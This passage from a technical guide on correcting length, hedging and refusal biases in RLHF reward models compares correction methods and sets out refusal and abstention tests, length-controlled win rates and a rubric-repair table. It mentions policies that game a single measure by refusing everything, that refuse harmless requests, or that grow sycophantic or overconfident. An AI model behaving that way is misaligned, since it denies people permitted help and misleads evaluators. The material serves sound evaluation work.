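| Correlation between score and length | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Errors on length-neutral pairs | 64% | 37% | 39% | 47% |
| Errors on length-sensitive pairs | 19% | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Average length of the policy's responses | 261 | 125 | 206 | 228 |
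| Policy's wins and losses against no correction | – | 25% and 45% | 28% and 31% | 37% and 28% |

Odin and balancing the pairs both removed the correlation with length and made the reward model less accurate. The policy trained on balanced pairs wrote less than half as much as the uncorrected policy and lost to it far more often than it won. The weighted method shortened responses only moderately and produced the best policy.

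The error rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Bu and colleagues divided the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. If "length-sensitive" mostly means that raters chose the longer response, any reward model that stops favouring length will make more errors on those pairs, even where raters chose the longer response out of habit. The comparisons between policies don't have this problem. GPT-4o judged them and may be biased toward long answers, but the weighted method's policy won with shorter responses than its opponent's.

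A length penalty can also do too little. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) trained a model over several rounds on its own responses and found that a length penalty shortened them only to a limited extent. Developers can't choose the strength of a correction from its formula, so they have to check how it changes the policy's responses.

### Testing the policy

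A policy can easily score well on any single measure, for example by refusing everything to avoid unsafe answers. The developer therefore needs two measures for each of the three questions.

A test of refusals needs one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill the weeds in a gravel path, and another of requests that the policy should decline. In an invented example, one model refuses 30 of 200 harmless requests and answers 2 of 200 harmful ones, while another refuses 4 and answers 10. The choice between them depends on what the 10 unsafe answers contain, so someone has to read them. OpenAI reported both rates in its Rule Based Rewards experiments, which revealed that cautious human labels had led to more refusals of harmless requests. Borderline requests need a third set, with a note for each prompt on which part of the answer is permissible.

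Public votes are only a partial test. Movva and colleagues recalculated the LMArena ranking after reversing votes against refusals of harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the site's Elo scale, enough to raise its expected win rate in an even contest to about 66 per cent, and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Of the 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. A developer who judged a rubric by the original ranking would have counted careful refusals as a fault.

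For hedging, a test should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. For example, a model might go from 60 right and 40 wrong to 55 right, 15 wrong and 30 abstentions. Its accuracy falls by 5 points, but it gives wrong answers less than half as often. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with a 75 per cent threshold, its score rises from −60 to +10. The test should also include questions that have no answer, such as one about a treaty that never existed, because a model that does well on ordinary questions can still invent answers to these. Free-form questions are better than multiple-choice ones for this purpose, since the damage from the length penalty showed up on TriviaQA but not on MMLU.

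Some models express doubt without abstaining, so the developer should also check that their hedged answers are wrong more often than their plain ones.

For length, the usual second measure is quality, but a grader that likes long answers will confuse the two. AlpacaEval, a public test in which a model grader compares a policy's answers with those of a fixed rival, deals with this through a length-controlled win rate. In simplified form, it fits a regression to the grader's verdicts:

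P(policy wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + g × length difference)))

Here s is the policy's advantage apart from length. Setting the length difference to zero gives the win rate the policy would have if its answers were as long as its rival's. Suppose a policy wins 58 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a total of 0.32 inside the exponential, and its extra length contributes 0.36 to that total. Then s is −0.04 and the length-controlled win rate is 49 per cent, so the apparent improvement came from length.

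Public rankings based on people's votes can apply the same idea, where it is called style control. The ranking adds terms for length and for formatting such as headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry regression that estimates each model's strength. Formatting needs its own terms because, on LMArena, Markdown formatting raised a response's win rate by 19 points even after Movva and colleagues adjusted for length.

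These adjustments are estimates. If a longer answer wins because it contains a step that the shorter one lacks, the regression may attribute the win to length and discount it. Comparing answers of similar length, as Hu and colleagues did, avoids the regression but has the drawbacks already described. It is safest to report the ordinary win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average length together. Lamparth and colleagues add that neither length-controlled AlpacaEval nor Chatbot Arena measures whether a policy has become more confident or more sycophantic, so a policy can score higher on both while getting worse in either respect.

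They recommend that developers track length, confidence and sycophancy when correcting any one of them, and repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different families. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

The same approach can test a change to the rubric. A developer can have raters label one set of pairs under the old version and again under the new one, train a small policy on each set of labels, and run all six measures on both. Each version needs several training runs, because even policies trained on identical labels can differ.

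### Choosing the repair

| Symptom | Likely fault in the rubric | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The longer response wins most pairs with equal content | No rule on length, or one that applies only to exact ties | Ask whether each part serves the user, and relabel pairs with equal content |
| Plain wrong answers beat hedged wrong answers | Raters have no reference answer | Supply one, and relabel the factual pairs |
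| The policy hedges plain facts | The rubric praises humility without saying when it applies | State the condition, and add pairs in which the plain answer wins |
| Bare refusals beat refusals with redirection | No rule on how to decline, or the length rule comes first | Rank the kinds of refusal, and put the length rule last |
| The policy refuses harmless requests | The forbidden list names topics instead of content | Narrow the list, and add refusals that should lose |
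| The policy answers harmful requests | Helpfulness comes before forbidden content | Reverse the order, and relabel the affected pairs |
| Answers leave out necessary steps | Raters look for padding before they check content | Put help before length, and weaken any length penalty |
| The policy sounds surer after a length correction | Probably none | Weaken the correction, and add pairs that reward useful hedges |
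| The labels pass but the reward model fails | Probably none | Add matched pairs and retrain, or correct the reward model |

The developer should rewrite the rubric if a careful rater who follows it exactly would still give the wrong verdict, or if two careful raters would give different ones. Collecting new labels under the old wording would repeat the problem. Checking five or ten failed matched pairs is usually enough to tell whether the rubric is at fault.

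If the wording is clear but the labels don't follow it, the raters need more practice and the developer needs new labels for the affected pairs. Swapping labels automatically is cheaper, but its accuracy depends on how the developer selects the pairs. Suppose the developer selects 1,000 pairs, checks 100 of them, and finds that 90 have the wrong label. Swapping all 1,000 would correct about 900 labels and make about 100 correct ones wrong. If only 60 of the 100 were wrong, the swap would correct about 600 labels and make about 400 correct ones wrong, so it would be better to send the pairs back to raters.

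Correcting the reward model makes sense when the labels pass their tests and the reward model doesn't. Retraining with extra matched pairs is the first thing to try, because the reward model can still learn when length or a hedge is useful. A direct correction like the one by Fein and colleagues takes much less time and suits a developer who can't retrain, for example because the reward model came from another company. The developer should keep the uncorrected version until a policy trained with the corrected one has passed the tests for refusals, hedging and length, including tests for faults the correction wasn't meant to fix.
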